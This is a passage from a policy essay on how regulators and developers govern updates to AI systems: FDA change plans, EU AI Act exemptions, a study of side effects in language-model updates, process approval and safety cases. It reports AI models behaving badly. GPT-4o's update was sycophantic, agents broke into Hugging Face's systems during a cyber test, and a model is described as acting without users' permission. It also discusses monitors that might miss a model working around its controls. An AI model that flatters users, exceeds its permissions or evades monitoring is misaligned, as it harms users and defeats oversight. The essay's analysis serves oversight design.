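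Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. The software combines the two models' results, or uses version 1 if the breathing measurement is missing.

The company tested both versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom had contributed to the training data. Of the 300, 83 had the disease. The protocol required the new version to meet the original minimums of 30% for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags) and 80% for specificity (the share of other patients whom it correctly leaves unflagged). The company also had to show that neither figure was 10 or more percentage points lower than in version 1.

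Version 2 passed. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. The 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 percentage points to a gain of 9.1, so the test ruled out a large loss but did not establish an improvement. The two versions gave the same answer for 96.7% of patients. Judging from the published percentages, version 2 changed the answer for ten patients, correctly for eight and incorrectly for two.

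The plan let the company add a new kind of model and new inputs without another FDA review, but it still had to produce evidence on real patients. However, the 10-point margin is generous for software that started at 41% sensitivity. In a large enough study, a version that was truly five points worse could pass. If a manufacturer compared each later version only with the one before, sensitivity could slip towards the 30% minimum over several updates. Comparing every version with the originally authorised one would limit the decline.

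Reusing the same test patients also becomes a problem over time. Testing two versions on the same 300 people makes the comparison fair. But if the company later tested many candidate versions on them and released the best, that version's score would be partly due to luck and would overstate how well the software works for new patients.

### How many devices have plans

Few manufacturers have followed this route. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, describes a research letter by Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues, who identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found plans for only 43 (5.4%). In 72% of those plans, they found all four elements they looked for: a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and arrangements for notifying users. The researchers used FDA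 databases, so some plans may contain elements that don't appear in the public record.

Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and think there are unidentified barriers. Another explanation is that many manufacturers do not retrain their devices. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024), by Wu, Wu, Rodolfa and colleagues, found that fewer than 2% of FDA-authorised AI devices reported an update that retrained them on new data. Nearly a quarter reported new functions or marketing claims, which a plan may not be able to cover. That study predates the FDA's final guidance, and manufacturers may have avoided retraining because each new version would have needed a submission. The low number of plans therefore doesn't show whether manufacturers dislike the scheme or have little use for it.

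### The European exemption

Article 43(4) of the AI Act contains a similar exemption for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial conformity assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. A system that adjusts to user feedback could therefore keep changing without a new assessment. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, because changes beyond them could create new risks.

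Many providers instead freeze a model and retrain it every few months. Article 43(4) does not mention this practice, but the Act's definition of a substantial modification excludes planned changes, and these providers can probably rely on that exclusion.

The European exemption is less specific than the American scheme. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail the provider must give about its planned changes. One provider might write "periodic retraining on recent data", while another might name the data sources, the tests and the largest shift in accuracy it will accept for any group of patients. An assessor could refuse the vaguer version, but the exemption provides no standard for deciding how much detail is enough.

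For the many systems that providers assess themselves, no outside assessor will see the plan. The provider would both write it and decide whether it was good enough. This would save time, but it would lack independent review, which is the FDA's main contribution. The exemption is closest to the American scheme when a notified body examines the system, as it does for many medical devices.

Medical devices raise another difficulty because the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which also applies to them, has no direct equivalent of the AI Act's "substantial modification". It deals with changes mainly through the manufacturer's quality management system and oversight by a notified body. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the best-known EU guidance on significant device changes applies only to certificates that predate the current regulation.

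Suppose a company plans to retrain its diagnostic software every quarter and includes this in its first assessment under the AI Act. The retraining would not need a new assessment under that Act. But the company would still have to ask its notified body whether the change needs to be examined under the device rules. If it does, the exemption would save little time. The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator agreed joint principles for change plans in 2023, and EU authorities could draw on these before the AI Act's duties for medical devices start in August 2028.

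### When an update changes more than planned

An assessor who approves a future change relies on the developer being able to confine its effects. Wu and colleagues gave an early warning that this can be difficult in the same 2024 study, which tested models that detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the models' performance fell by as much as 0.18 at new hospitals. Retraining on a new hospital's data raised performance there by up to 0.23, but the retrained models did significantly worse at the original hospital.

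This is a single example from medical imaging, but it shows what a change plan needs to test. A manufacturer that planned to "retrain on data from new sites" and then tested only at those sites would have reported a success. The FDA's allowance for local changes could avoid this problem, because each hospital could keep a version suited to its own patients, but the manufacturer would then have to test and monitor many versions.

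Usama and Qadir (2026) measured the problem in language models in *Where Did the Update Go?*, a preprint whose results are provisional. In their method, before training an update, the developer declares a region, the kinds of input on which it intends the model's decisions to change. It publishes a hash of the declaration, a short code that would no longer match if someone altered the text. After training, the developer runs the old and new models on the same queries and measures how often their decisions differ outside the region, a share the paper calls leakage.

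The order matters because a developer could otherwise draw the region around whatever had changed and report no leakage. The developer also has to report the region's size, since a region that covers every possible input can never leak. The count only compares two models, so a developer can use ordinary customer queries without knowing the correct answers.

Usama and Qadir tested six open models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Their main test pool contained 34,136 multiple-choice and classification queries from eleven domains, including medicine, law and news. They counted the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's decision.

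The updates trained the models for narrow purposes that a business might have. A medical update used 2,000 medical exam questions, and a legal update used 2,000 questions about court cases. A "policy" update used 2,000 news articles to teach the model a company rule that science and technology stories belong under business. Most of these updates used LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving the original parameters alone and training a small set of extra ones.

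| Model and update | Queries in declared region | Decisions changed inside it | Decisions changed outside it (leakage) | Share of all changes that fell inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, medical | 18.4% | 22.1% | 9.9% | 33.5% |
| Qwen 7B, legal | 11.1% | 24.2% | 9.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen 7B, policy | 8.9% | 23.7% | 21.8% | 9.7% |
| Llama 8B, medical | 18.4% | 23.8% | 15.9% | 25.2% |
| Llama 8B, legal | 11.1% | 35.9% | 15.6% | 22.3% |
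| Llama 8B, policy | 8.9% | 25.4% | 30.5% | 7.6% |

Across the medical, legal and policy updates trained with LoRA, only about 7–36% of the changed decisions fell inside the declared region. The policy update did worst. Its declared region, news classification, made up 8.9% of the queries and about 8–10% of the changes, which is about the share expected by chance. Random variation can't explain these results, because fewer than 1% of decisions changed when Usama and Qadir reran an unchanged model with the queries grouped differently, which slightly alters rounding.

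Part of the policy result came from a flaw in the training data. The news questions always listed their options in the same order, with business as option C. The model partly learned to choose the letter C, and more than 80% of its changed answers outside the region became C. When Usama and Qadir shuffled the options, leakage fell from 21.8% to 7.9% in Qwen and from 30.5% to 11.4% in Llama. A careful developer would have shuffled the options from the start, but leakage remained high even after shuffling.

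An ordinary accuracy test would have caught the policy update, which lowered accuracy outside the region by 7–11 points, but it would have missed the medical and legal updates. Those updates switched 7–13% of decisions outside the region from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but the two kinds of switch almost cancelled out, so accuracy there moved by at most 1.3 points. The FDA's protocol includes a check that other performance has not worsened, but a manufacturer that compared only average accuracy could pass this check while giving many users different answers. IMVARIA also compared its versions patient by patient, which reveals such switches.

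### Why a limit on total change does not work

A regulator might try to control side effects by limiting the share of all decisions that an update may change. Usama and Qadir show why this would block useful updates. Let m be the share of queries inside the declared region, λ_in the share of decisions that change inside it, and λ the leakage. The share of all decisions that change, φ, is then

φ = mλ_in + (1 − m)λ

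For the policy update on Qwen, m was 8.9% and λ_in was 23.7%. Their product means that at least 2.1% of all decisions would have changed even with no leakage, so a regulator that capped total change at 2% would have rejected the update even if it had been perfectly confined. With the actual leakage of 21.8%, the formula gives a total change of about 22%, nearly all of it outside the region. A limit on λ avoids this problem because it doesn't restrict how much the developer can change inside the declared region.

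However, the method also counts improvements as leakage. The medical update, for example, made Qwen slightly more accurate outside medicine. The method shows where an update had an effect, but the developer still has to test whether the changes were good.

Declaring larger regions would not solve the problem either, because an assessor would learn little from such a broad plan. Usama and Qadir found that a short pilot run predicted fairly well which decisions an update would change. But to keep leakage down to 5%, a developer would have had to declare 19–40% of all queries as places where the model might change.

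### Training the model to stay inside the region

Usama and Qadir looked for a predictor of leakage and found one in the probabilities that a model gives to each answer. They measured how far the new model's probabilities had moved from the old model's on queries outside the region, using KL divergence, a standard measure that is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Across 256 trained variants, leakage and KL divergence had a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that the variants would be in the same order on both.

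Part of this link has a mathematical explanation. If g is the gap between the probabilities of the old model's two most likely answers, its decision can change only if the KL divergence on that query is at least g²/2. If the old model gives those answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, the gap is 0.2, and a divergence of 0.02 may be enough to change the decision. If the probabilities are 90% and 10%, the divergence must be at least 0.32. Close decisions are therefore the easiest to change, even when the update is unrelated to their subject.

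The usual precautions of training more gently, penalizing movement away from the old model, or mixing in old examples either left too much leakage or removed much of the intended change. When Usama and Qadir applied the policy update at a quarter of its strength, for example, leakage fell to 4.4–7.5%, but the share of science and technology stories that the model newly filed under business also fell, from about 83 percentage points to 36–45.

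The remedy that worked, called anchoring, gives the model an additional goal during training. The developer collects unmarked queries in the format that the model will meet in use. It then penalises the new model for moving away from the old model's answer probabilities on those queries:

training loss = loss on the new task + β × KL divergence from the old model

The developer chooses the penalty's weight, β. With β at 1, leakage from the policy update fell from 21.8% to 1.6% in Qwen and from 30.5% to 2.7% in Llama, and both models still learned the new rule. Leakage from the medical update fell from 9.9% to 3.3% in Qwen and from 15.9% to 5.2% in Llama, and a stronger penalty reduced it further. The format of the queries mattered more than their subject, and general chat text barely helped protect multiple-choice answers.

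Anchoring removed some of the update's already small benefit. On the full set of medical queries, the ordinary update improved Qwen's accuracy by 2.8 points, while the anchored versions improved it by 1.5–2.2 points. Even with anchoring, no version of the Mistral model could reliably show leakage below 5%. When a developer retrained all of a model's parameters, anchoring helped only partly unless the steps were very small.

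Average leakage can also be low when a model fails seriously on some kinds of query. In another experiment, Usama and Qadir trained models to replace 400 facts with false ones. After anchoring, leakage was only 5.3% in Qwen and 7.3% in Llama, but the models changed 89–90% of their answers to similar questions about other people and things. An assessor would therefore need separate limits for the groups of queries that matter most, such as questions to a medical system about children's doses.

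### How many queries an audit needs

An assessor can check a claim about leakage by sampling. If the true leakage is 5%, one random query from outside the region shows no change with probability 0.95, and n independent queries all show no change with probability 0.95ⁿ. To rule out leakage of 5% or more with 95% confidence, the assessor needs 0.95ⁿ to be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, or about 58.4. The update passes if the assessor decides in advance to test 59 queries and finds no change in any of them.

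Real audits need more than 59 queries, partly because even a good update usually leaks a little. If its true leakage is 2%, the chance that 59 queries show no change is only about 30%, so the update would fail the test about 70% of the time. The assessor needs a larger sample and a pass threshold that allows some changes.

Developers are also likely to check results as they come in and stop when they look good, which gives a bad update many chances to pass. In a simulation with a 2% limit, Usama and Qadir recalculated an ordinary 95% bound after every five queries. This procedure wrongly passed 33% of the updates whose leakage was exactly at the limit, instead of the intended 5%. They therefore used tests that remain valid however often someone checks the results. A developer that tries several versions and picks the best needs a further correction, because one may pass by luck.

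| Situation, with a 5% limit on leakage | Queries needed from outside the region |
|---|---|
| Sample size fixed in advance, no changes found | 59 |
| Continuous checking allowed, no changes found | 72 |
| Continuous checking, four candidate versions and four possible limits, no changes found | 126 |
| Six anchored updates to Qwen and Llama in the main audit | 200–1,750 |

The figures of 72 and 126 come from applying the preprint's formula to a 5% limit. Even the largest number in the table is small for a company whose product handles thousands of queries a day, and nobody has to mark the answers. Ensuring that the queries are independent is harder. A thousand queries from one customer may be so similar that they provide little more evidence than a few dozen. The assessor also needs queries that the developer did not use to train or choose the new version.

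Small leaks add up over a series of updates. Usama and Qadir prove that the total drift outside all the declared regions can't exceed the sum of the individual leaks. After four updates in a row, they found a drift of 19.0% in Qwen and 41.1% in Llama without anchoring, and 4.3% and 5.8% with it. If each update leaks 5%, however, the guarantee becomes worthless after 20 updates, when the sum reaches 100%. At the rate of one update every 17 days in the Future Society's sample, this would take about eleven months. CERRE suggests a periodic check on accumulated changes. An assessor could use the same measure for this check by comparing the current model directly with the one it originally assessed.

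### Chatbots and the GPT-4o update

The method failed on open-ended chat. Usama and Qadir gave the models 2,000 ordinary requests and used another model to judge whether the old and new responses had substantially the same content. They first reran the unchanged models with the requests grouped differently, which alone changed the substance of 21.4% of Qwen's responses and 11.4% of Llama's, because a tiny numerical difference early in a long response can change the rest of it.

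Updates without anchoring changed 40–51% of responses. Anchoring with multiple-choice queries reduced this to about 23–25% for Qwen and 28–36% for Llama, but no update could be shown to have leakage below 5%, or even below 10%. Usama and Qadir did not check the judging model against human judges, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Running the models deterministically could remove much of the background variation, but they did not test this.

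For now, therefore, a regulator could more easily apply a leakage limit to software that produces a diagnosis or a shortlist than to a general assistant. Even for the simpler software, the evidence comes from benchmark questions and small updates. Usama and Qadir did not test real customer traffic as it changes over time, or the large training runs behind developers' main releases.

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 shows how a change to an assistant can go wrong. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later because it was sycophantic, not only flattering users but also endorsing their doubts and impulses. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had done well in standard tests and that users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for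 sycophancy and went ahead.

OpenAI had planned several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that together they had probably weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The FDA asks manufacturers to assess changes in combination because of risks like this. But a plan would have helped only if its tests had covered sycophancy, since otherwise the update could have passed them all. Monitoring and a way to restore the old version limited the damage, which is a good argument for including both in any plan.

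### When a planned update upsets another system

An update can also stay within its plan and still cause harm elsewhere. The hospital in CERRE's example uses four AI systems from different vendors. System B uses the surgical risk score from System A when suggesting anaesthetic doses, and System D uses results from the ward alarm, System C, to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

The recalibration that improves System A's scores for elderly patients falls under a change plan, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But suppose it moves an elderly patient from high risk to medium risk. System B may be less cautious with the anaesthetic, and System C may wait longer before raising the alarm. System D could then treat the patient as ready to leave intensive care because System C has reported no problem.

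A leakage test of System A would not find this failure. Its vendor declared that scores for elderly patients would change, and they did. The failure arises because the other systems rely on the old meaning of those scores. The hospital could catch it by testing all four systems together on past patients' records before installing the update. It would need advance notice and access to the new version, and somebody would have to pay for the test.

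A change plan could require the vendor to give that notice. The FDA already expects manufacturers to explain in their plans how they will tell users about an update, but a release note about better accuracy for elderly patients might not alert anyone to a problem with the anaesthetic. In Europe, CERRE finds that the AI Act contains little on how companies along a chain should notify each other of changes. The vendor of System A may not know that other systems use its scores.

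## Approving the developer's safety process instead of each version

A change plan covers only the changes that a developer can describe in advance. Another approach is to approve the way the developer handles changes, including those nobody has thought of yet. The assessor examines how the developer tests a new version, who decides to release it, how staff monitor it in use and how they withdraw it if it goes wrong. If these procedures are sound, the developer can release new versions on its own authority for as long as the approval lasts.

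Supporters of approving the process argue that a developer's procedures change more slowly than its products. A developer that updates its models every few weeks may use much the same release procedure all year. The assessor's workload wouldn't grow with every release, and the developer could issue an urgent fix the same day under a procedure the assessor had already checked. This approach assumes that a developer with good procedures will rarely release an unsafe version. Regulators of medical software and of cars have both experimented with relying on that assumption.

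### The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot

In July 2017 the FDA began a pilot programme to "pre-certify" companies that make medical software. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA official Brendan O'Leary said the aim was to replace "episodic" oversight with a more continuous kind, based on what the agency could learn about an organisation. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* says that the FDA would appraise a company's "excellence", decide whether a particular product needed a review before sale, shorten the review if it did, and then check how the product performed in real use.

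More than 100 companies applied and the FDA chose nine, including Apple and Fitbit, according to Applied Clinical Trials. The FDA stopped at nine because an American agency needs clearance from the White House budget office before it collects identical information from ten or more parties.

FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), describes two kinds of test. In one, staff went back to products they had already reviewed and replaced some of the usual software documents with a summary of the company's appraisal. Reviewers could work with a bare statement that the company was pre-certified, if they weren't expected to look further, or with a detailed report that they could examine in full. Medium-length summaries raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had never seen an appraisal. An AI regulator might find the same,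 and would then have to choose between trusting a process certificate completely and reading the evidence behind it.

In the other test, volunteer companies submitted new products through De Novo, a route for new types of low- or moderate-risk devices. The FDA compared its ordinary review with a "mock" file built on the company's appraisal. Few products qualified. De Novo decisions also set conditions for every later device that is substantially equivalent, so conditions designed for appraised companies would have applied to competitors the FDA had never appraised. The agency had no power to demand extra information. The nine companies volunteered a good deal, but the FDA struggled to turn their different records into a consistent method.

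In September 2022 the FDA concluded that the approach was not practical under existing law and that a new system would need legislation. Three months later, Congress gave the agency authority to approve change plans, which apply to individual devices. Silverman, a former head of device compliance at the FDA, argues in *Digital Health Precertification* that approving the developer's process deserves a second look and more support from Congress.

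The pilot can't show whether pre-certification is safe, because every product in it still went through the ordinary review. No device reached patients based only on an appraisal of its maker, so nobody could compare the results of the two approaches. The legal obstacles were specific to the FDA, but an AI regulator would probably also have trouble comparing companies' records, since developers organise their testing in different ways.

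### Software updates in cars

Carmakers now change a vehicle's software long after selling it, often wirelessly. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), issued by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires a manufacturer to have a software update management system, a set of procedures for preparing, checking, recording and delivering updates. If the national approval authority finds the procedures adequate, it issues a certificate of compliance. SecureWorld reports that the certificate lasts at most three years, that the authority may check compliance at any time, and that it can withdraw a vehicle's approval if the manufacturer breaks the rules.

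For each update, the manufacturer has to determine whether the information used to approve the vehicle needs changing, whether the old test results still cover the modified vehicle, and whether any changed function affects the approval. It records the update's purpose, the systems the update may affect, and whether it sought a new approval. It also has to confirm that the update passed its tests.

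A manufacturer with the certificate still needs approval for the car itself. Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, gives the example of new steering software that affects compliance with Regulation 79, the UN's steering rules. The manufacturer must obtain an extension of the steering approval. The software's identification number then changes from 0023 to 0024, and the certificate's extension number from 00 to 01. According to UL, a certification company, an inspector can read the identification number from the vehicle to check the approval status of its functions. An update to the music player that affected no approved system would not need an extension.

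The authority therefore relies on the manufacturer to sort its updates correctly, and reviews only the important ones itself. Sorting is easier for cars than for language models, because engineers can usually trace which components a change to the steering software will affect, and Regulation 79 specifies what the steering has to do. Usama and Qadir's narrow updates to language models also changed answers on unrelated subjects, so a developer with excellent records could still sort such an update wrongly.

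The car rules also allow for changes in the standard for a good process. A newer version of Regulation 156, the 01 series of amendments, may require manufacturers to revise their management systems. For this reason, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) records a proposal to name the series on each certificate, so that officials can see which version of the rules a company has met. Whether older certificates should remain valid is a separate question, and a UN working group was still discussing the continued validity of approvals in May 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

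### Management standards and published frameworks for AI

The general standard for managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. An organisation that adopts it assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks and effects on people, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects what it finds. Private certification bodies can check this work and issue certificates, which normally last three years, with a surveillance audit each year. The standard applies to a hospital that buys AI as well as to a company that trains it, and it does not specify test results that a model must achieve.

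European standards bodies are writing a separate standard, prEN 18286, for the quality management system that the AI Act requires of providers of high-risk AI. Nannini and colleagues report that this draft completed its public enquiry in January 2026, ahead of the other main standards for the Act.

California took a different route in 2025 with SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks, which explain how they assess catastrophic risks, apply safeguards and respond to serious incidents. Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the law doesn't require an independent audit.

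The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about updates. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Under its safety and security chapter, the developer writes a framework for the company and, for each of its most capable models, a "model report" explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The developer sends both to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator.

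The developer must reassess the framework every 12 months, or earlier if it has reason to think that the framework or its compliance has become materially inadequate. A serious incident or a safeguard that no longer works well could be such a reason. The developer must also update a model report when something materially undermines the report's case that the risks are acceptable. The Code's examples include further training, access to new tools, a serious incident and a material improvement in evaluation methods. The developer may therefore have to reassess a model that hasn't changed because a better test has become available. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

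The developer also has to send an updated report for its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's abilities, behaviour and access to tools haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a model already assessed.

To use that last exemption, the developer needs a reference model that has been through the full risk assessment or went on sale before the Code's safety chapter appeared. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the reference on relevant capability benchmarks, and have no known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would be likely to raise the risk. If these conditions are met, the developer doesn't have to bring in the independent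 evaluators it would normally need. The comparison saves work when a company releases a smaller or cheaper version of a model. But models with similar scores can behave differently, as they did in Usama and Qadir's medical and legal updates, and the developer makes the comparison itself.

| Document | Longest interval between reviews | What can prompt an earlier review |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 certificate | 3 years | A check by the authority, or a change to the management system |
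| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | 3 years, normally with annual audits | Depends on the certification body |
| SB 53 framework | 1 year | The developer's own decision to change it |
| EU Code framework | 1 year | Signs that it is inadequate or that the developer is not following it |
| EU Code model report | 6 months for the most capable models, with exceptions | A material change in the model, its use, its incidents or the available tests |

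Developers can address more than one of these rules in a single document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the California law and the EU Code, and cites ISO 42001 among the standards that informed it. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI formally assesses the framework at least once a year, and the people who can propose changes include its head of safety systems, chief information security officer and general counsel.

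### What a safety case contains

A framework describes what a company will do with its models in general, but the assessor still needs to know why a particular model is safe enough. Safety engineers explain this in a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends safety cases as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

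Suppose a developer wants to show that people can't use its model to carry out a serious cyberattack. A safety case would contain:

- **A claim:** releasing the model does not create an unacceptable risk of cyberattack.
- **An argument:** a serious attack requires several steps, and the model can't complete one that attackers would find hard to do by other means.
- **Evidence:** skilled testers gave the model 200 tasks that require this step, and it completed none.
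- **Assumptions:** the testers got the best performance the model was capable of, and users will not have tools that the testers lacked.

The claim usually splits into a tree of smaller claims, each with its own evidence. An assessor can challenge any of them, for example by pointing out that the testers may have been too inexperienced or that attackers may have an easy way around the missing step. If the developer later connects the model to a new tool, an assumption fails even though the model and its test results haven't changed.

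A conventional safety case is a document that may be hundreds of pages long. After an update, someone has to reread it to find which claims the update has undermined. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Carmen Cârlan and colleagues borrowed methods from the makers of self-driving cars and proposed linking claims to safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold. When a measurement crosses its threshold, software marks the claim that depends on it, and the developer can follow the links from there to the larger claims it supports. The paper demonstrates the method on a safety case about cyberattacks.

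In the example above, the indicator could be the share of the 200 tasks that the model completes, with a threshold of 2%. If a new version completes 5%, the developer has to review the claim about the missing step and the overall claim about cyberattacks. A separate claim about protecting customers' data may not need review. An assessor who had accepted the original case could focus on the affected claims. The EU's Blue Guide similarly lets a manufacturer reuse tests that a modification doesn't affect. But the software can only mark claims that somebody has written down and linked to the right measurement.

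### OpenAI's proposal for frontier training

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' cyber abilities. Developers had mostly discussed safety cases as a condition for release, but this damage happened before any release. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called this an aspiration and acknowledged that it is difficult to make a case for AI as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power.

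The case would cover the model's training, its containment and the monitoring of its behaviour. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. After the training team completes the case, another employee looks for gaps, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent, to which the team must respond. Senior leaders, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case. The company must be ready to pause every affected run immediately if someone finds a new problem, such as a security hole, that could invalidate the case.

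This last rule resembles a dynamic safety case, because new knowledge can suspend permission the company has already given. However, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines don't cover deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that even full compliance would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count a model's attempt to do harm as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it.

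OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before its release. This is a strict form of the process, but OpenAI's own staff and board committee oversee the decisions, and no public authority approves the result.

### When a model's reasoning becomes harder to monitor

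Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use automated monitors to read it. OpenAI calls a model more "monitorable" if its reasoning and actions let a monitor detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour more reliably. A new model can be less monitorable than the one before, as OpenAI reported with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026.

Suppose a developer has a safety case for letting employees use a model with access to company tools. Its overall claim is that the model will not cause serious harm by working around its controls. The developer trains a successor and repeats all its tests. The results match the old ones, except that the monitor now catches 60% of planted examples of bad behaviour, down from 95%. The safety case requires 90%. (These numbers are invented.) *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo Research,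 an independent assessor, agreed in November 2026 to examine the first four claims in the table at OpenAI. The other claims concern containment and response.

| Claim | Main evidence | After the monitor's score falls |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage the model to work around controls | Review of training tasks and rewards | Stands, unless reviewers relied on the model's written reasoning |
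| Demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour | Records of the model's actions | Stands for what the model did, but is weaker on why |
| The model has not attempted it during internal use | The monitor raised no alarm | Needs review |
| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt | Planted examples | Fails |
| The model cannot reach the internet from its training environment | Network barriers, and repeated attempts to break them | Stands |
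| Staff will pause the model soon after a serious alarm | Records of past responses | Stands, but only helps if there is an alarm |

The claim about internal use is easy to overlook because its evidence, a month without alarms, looks the same as before. That evidence is now much weaker, because the new monitor has a 40% chance of missing any one attempt by the model, compared with 5% for the old one. With three independent attempts, the chance of missing them all rises from about 0.01% to 6.4%. The attempts may not be independent, since a monitor that misses one may also miss others like it.

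The overall claim no longer has enough support, so the developer should not give the new model the same access. But the claim about network barriers still supports research in a closed environment. The developer could also give the model fewer tools, monitor its actions more closely or retrain it, and then reassess the claims that depended on its reasoning. If the developer only lowered the required score from 90% to 60%, the software would show a valid safety case again although the model would be no safer, so an assessor would need to see changes to the thresholds as well as the measurements.

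### Unsafe versions from a good process

The main objection to approving a process is that customers use the models it produces, and even a careful process can produce an unsafe one, as OpenAI's did with the flattering GPT-4o update. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees' use of a new long-running model revealed failures that existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Supporters can argue that the process worked because the company found and corrected its own mistake. Critics can answer that the model was already in use by then, and that the failures would have been worse if the public had been using it instead of a limited group of employees.

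OpenAI's process caught problems in a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before release. The model did worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty and sometimes went ahead with tasks without the user's permission, so the company cancelled the release. This is better evidence for process approval than a written policy is, because the company gave up a finished product. But it is one case, and most of what outsiders know about the models OpenAI held back comes from OpenAI.

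The developer can also rewrite its process. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause development of more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a version built on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If a regulator had approved Anthropic's process in January because of the pledge to pause, the approval would have been out of date within weeks.

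Anthropic's reason is that if one company stops while others continue, it loses ground and the overall danger may not fall. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and the technology has great benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. He does want the industry to slow down, and proposes laws requiring risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators inside companies and limits on the speed of development.

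Supporters of process approval reply that developers must be able to revise their procedures because safety methods improve. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that the early policies set conditions for halting development but also allowed for updates as developers learned more. Some revisions make a process stricter. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI introduced a rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. The company estimated that the new monitoring added 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. A regulator that froze the process would have delayed this improvement.

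The supporters' better answer is to let an outsider decide whether a revised process still deserves approval. Under UN Regulation 156, a carmaker must tell the authority about changes that affect its certificate, and the authority decides whether to check again. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for quality management systems that a notified body has approved. California requires only that a developer publish the change and the reasons for it, so a company could withdraw a promise to pause without anyone's approval. A regulator could let developers tighten their rules immediately and require approval before they loosen them. It would still have to judge mixed revisions such as Anthropic's, which dropped a commitment and added new reports.

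Even a fixed set of rules depends on people following them under pressure. David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. He has since left the company and says it does not take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports his argument that safety depends on culture as well as on rules and laws. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The FDA hoped to assess a "culture of quality" in its pilot but could not develop a consistent way to do so, even with nine willing companies.

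## Keeping outside assessors at work between approvals

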